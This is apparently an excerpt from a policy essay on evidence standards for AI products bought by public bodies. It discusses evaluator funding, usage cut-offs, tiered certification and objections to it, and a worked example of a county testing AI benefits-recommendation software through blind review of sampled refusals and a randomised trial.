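None of the four schemes settles who pays the outside expert, although vendor funding gets the most attention. For school purchases, the Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* recommends recording who validated a product and whether they have a financial interest in its sale. This would cost almost nothing and would let a buyer give less weight to a developer's own results. A state could go further by choosing the evaluator itself and charging the vendor a fixed fee, so that evaluators would have no reason to fear losing work over a harsh review.

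No scheme properly addresses usage cut-offs, which exclude cases where staff didn't follow the AI. Suppose a benefits office shows staff an AI recommendation on 1,000 applications. They follow it on 600 simple ones, which take 20 days on average, and ignore it on 400 hard ones, which take 45. The vendor could advertise an average of 20 days, compared with 30 for applications handled without the software. But the average for all 1,000 is also 30 days, so the software saved no time. Asking which applications were left out might reveal this, but a rule that every assigned case must be counted would prevent it.

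Expiry dates are also missing. The federal deadline of April 2026 made some agencies withdraw systems, but an agency can renew a waiver every year without better evidence. Germany's time limit for health apps remains the better model.

The criminal justice framework deals best with ratings that stay in force after the product has changed. But the right to refuse an update may be of little use if the vendor runs one online version for all its customers. A right to leave the contract without a penalty would be more useful.

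Only the certification proposal deals directly with disagreement between reviewers. Its checks would work best if two certifiers sometimes received the same evidence without knowing about each other. Under the criminal justice framework, two counties could put the same product in different categories, and neither would have to explain the difference.

### Objections to grading AI this way

High standards favour large companies, which can pay for audits and wait for the results. *The Evidence Ladder* replies that medicines and aircraft also go through staged testing. But a few large companies dominate the market for big airliners, so that comparison partly supports the objection. The paper's better replies are that low-stakes products need little proof and that small developers can share test materials.

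Sharing whole evaluations would help more. Suppose an outside validation costs $100,000. If 20 counties each require their own, the vendor pays $2 million. If they all accept the same one, the cost is $5,000 per county, and each county can add a small test on its own cases.

Delaying a good tool also harms people. Ho and colleagues reply that clear goals and evidence can help useful products spread faster, but this happens only if buyers look at the evidence. A randomised trial reduces the harm from delay because half the cases get the tool immediately.

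Low standards can mislead buyers, who may see the word "certified" and never learn that the product has only the entry-level certificate. Papakonstantinou and colleagues defend a base tier because companies can reach it with evidence they already have. That is a fair reason to have one, but "not yet tested in use" would be a more honest name. The ladder's lowest level is named "lab tests and anecdotes", a label few vendors would use in their marketing.

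A single grade can also hide important differences between the institution where a product was studied and the one buying it. Pilots often start in large hospitals and highly ranked universities, and the product then goes to places with fewer staff and different users. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, describe two AI projects in a large public school system that worked well technically but got stuck at the pilot stage. One estimated young children's body measurements from photographs. The team collected data and built an early model within two months, but then needed more than six months to get approval and access at additional schools. The project also needed somewhere to refer the children the system flagged.

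One proposal is to assess the buyer as well as the product, covering the buyer's working practices, data, human oversight, long-term budget and legal position. These assessments are deliberately not combined into a score, but are used to decide how far to go, such as running a limited pilot. Avoiding a combined score seems right, because excellent data can't compensate for having nobody to act on the results. A product's grade is still useful for ruling out weak candidates before a buyer spends time on these questions.

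### A county buying benefits software

Suppose a county receives 20,000 applications for benefits a year, 16,000 of them from eligible people. A vendor offers an AI system that recommends whether to approve each application. The vendor reports that the system was 94 percent accurate on past cases. In another county's pilot, the average wait fell from 30 days to 24 after staff started using the system. The pilot had no comparison group, and no outsider has tested the system.

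| Claim | Evidence so far | Grade | What to ask for next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy: applicants get decisions sooner | A pilot without a comparison group | Bottom tier, if a proper study is under way | A randomised trial |
| Safety: it recommends refusing fewer than 1 in 100 eligible people | One accuracy figure from the vendor | Insufficient evidence | An outside check of its refusals |

The efficacy grade is low because waits may have fallen for other reasons, such as fewer applications. Ho and colleagues describe a trial in Colorado that shows how a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Staff handling benefits claims used generative AI to help establish the facts. The staff liked the tool, and results improved on past performance, but the randomised comparison did not show the time savings the researchers had expected. The trial did suggest that different reviewers might reach more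 consistent decisions with the tool, which could be a good reason to buy it.

The accuracy figure is very weak evidence of safety. At 94 percent, the software would get 1,200 recommendations a year wrong. Those mistakes could affect anywhere from none to 7.5 percent of eligible applicants, depending on how many refused someone eligible rather than approved someone ineligible. The vendor may also have counted a recommendation as correct whenever it matched the old decision, even if the old decision was wrong.

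This evidence reaches Level 2 of the five-level ladder at best, while welfare decisions require a Level 4 pilot followed by Level 5. A county could also borrow the criminal justice framework, although it wasn't written for benefits offices. The risk would be substantial because the software affects access to services. The opportunity rating is less certain. Because the framework accepts "evidence from pilots", a team could choose "careful implementation" on a generous reading or "generally avoid" on a stricter one. The stricter reading is better here because the pilot didn't show that the software caused the improvement.

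The county should first ask the vendor how many wrongful refusals are behind the accuracy figure, which version was tested, and who ran and paid for the tests. It should also make sure the contract allows testing and publication of the results.

The county can then run the software on last year's applications without acting on its recommendations. Suppose the software recommends refusing 4,000. The safety claim allows at most 160 wrongful refusals (1 percent of 16,000), which is 4 percent of those 4,000. A university or the state auditor could draw 200 refusals at random, mix them with 200 approvals and give them to experienced staff who can't see the recommendations. If no more than three of the 200 refusals are wrong, the county can be about 95 percent confident that the claim is true for last year's applicants. Reviewing the 400 files at half an hour each takes 200 hours.

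A random sample of 200 refusals would include only about 20 from a group that makes up a tenth of all refusals. The county should therefore draw extra files for groups that the software might treat worse, such as people who apply in Spanish.

If the software passes, the county can run a six-month trial in which staff see its recommendations for a randomly chosen half of new applications. Staff would still make every decision, and a second person would check every refusal in both groups before it took effect. The county should count every application in the group it was assigned to, even if staff ignored the software.

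About 400 applications in each group would be enough to detect a three-day reduction in waiting time, if the standard deviation is 15 days. Testing safety takes more applications. If staff alone wrongly refuse 1 percent of eligible people, detecting a rise to 2 percent takes about 2,900 applications in each group. The county receives that many in three and a half months, so six months is enough for both questions.

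Because the trial covers only one site, a clearinghouse with rules like the WWC's would rate a significant benefit as "promising" at best. The result would be stronger evidence for this county, since the trial involves the county's own staff and applicants. Another county should treat the result as a reason to run its own check of 200 refusals.

If waiting times fall and wrongful refusals don't rise, the county could approve that version for 12 months and repeat the check of refusals after any major update. If waiting times don't fall, it should stop paying unless the trial finds some other benefit worth the price. If the vendor won't allow any of these tests, the county should buy something else or keep its current process.
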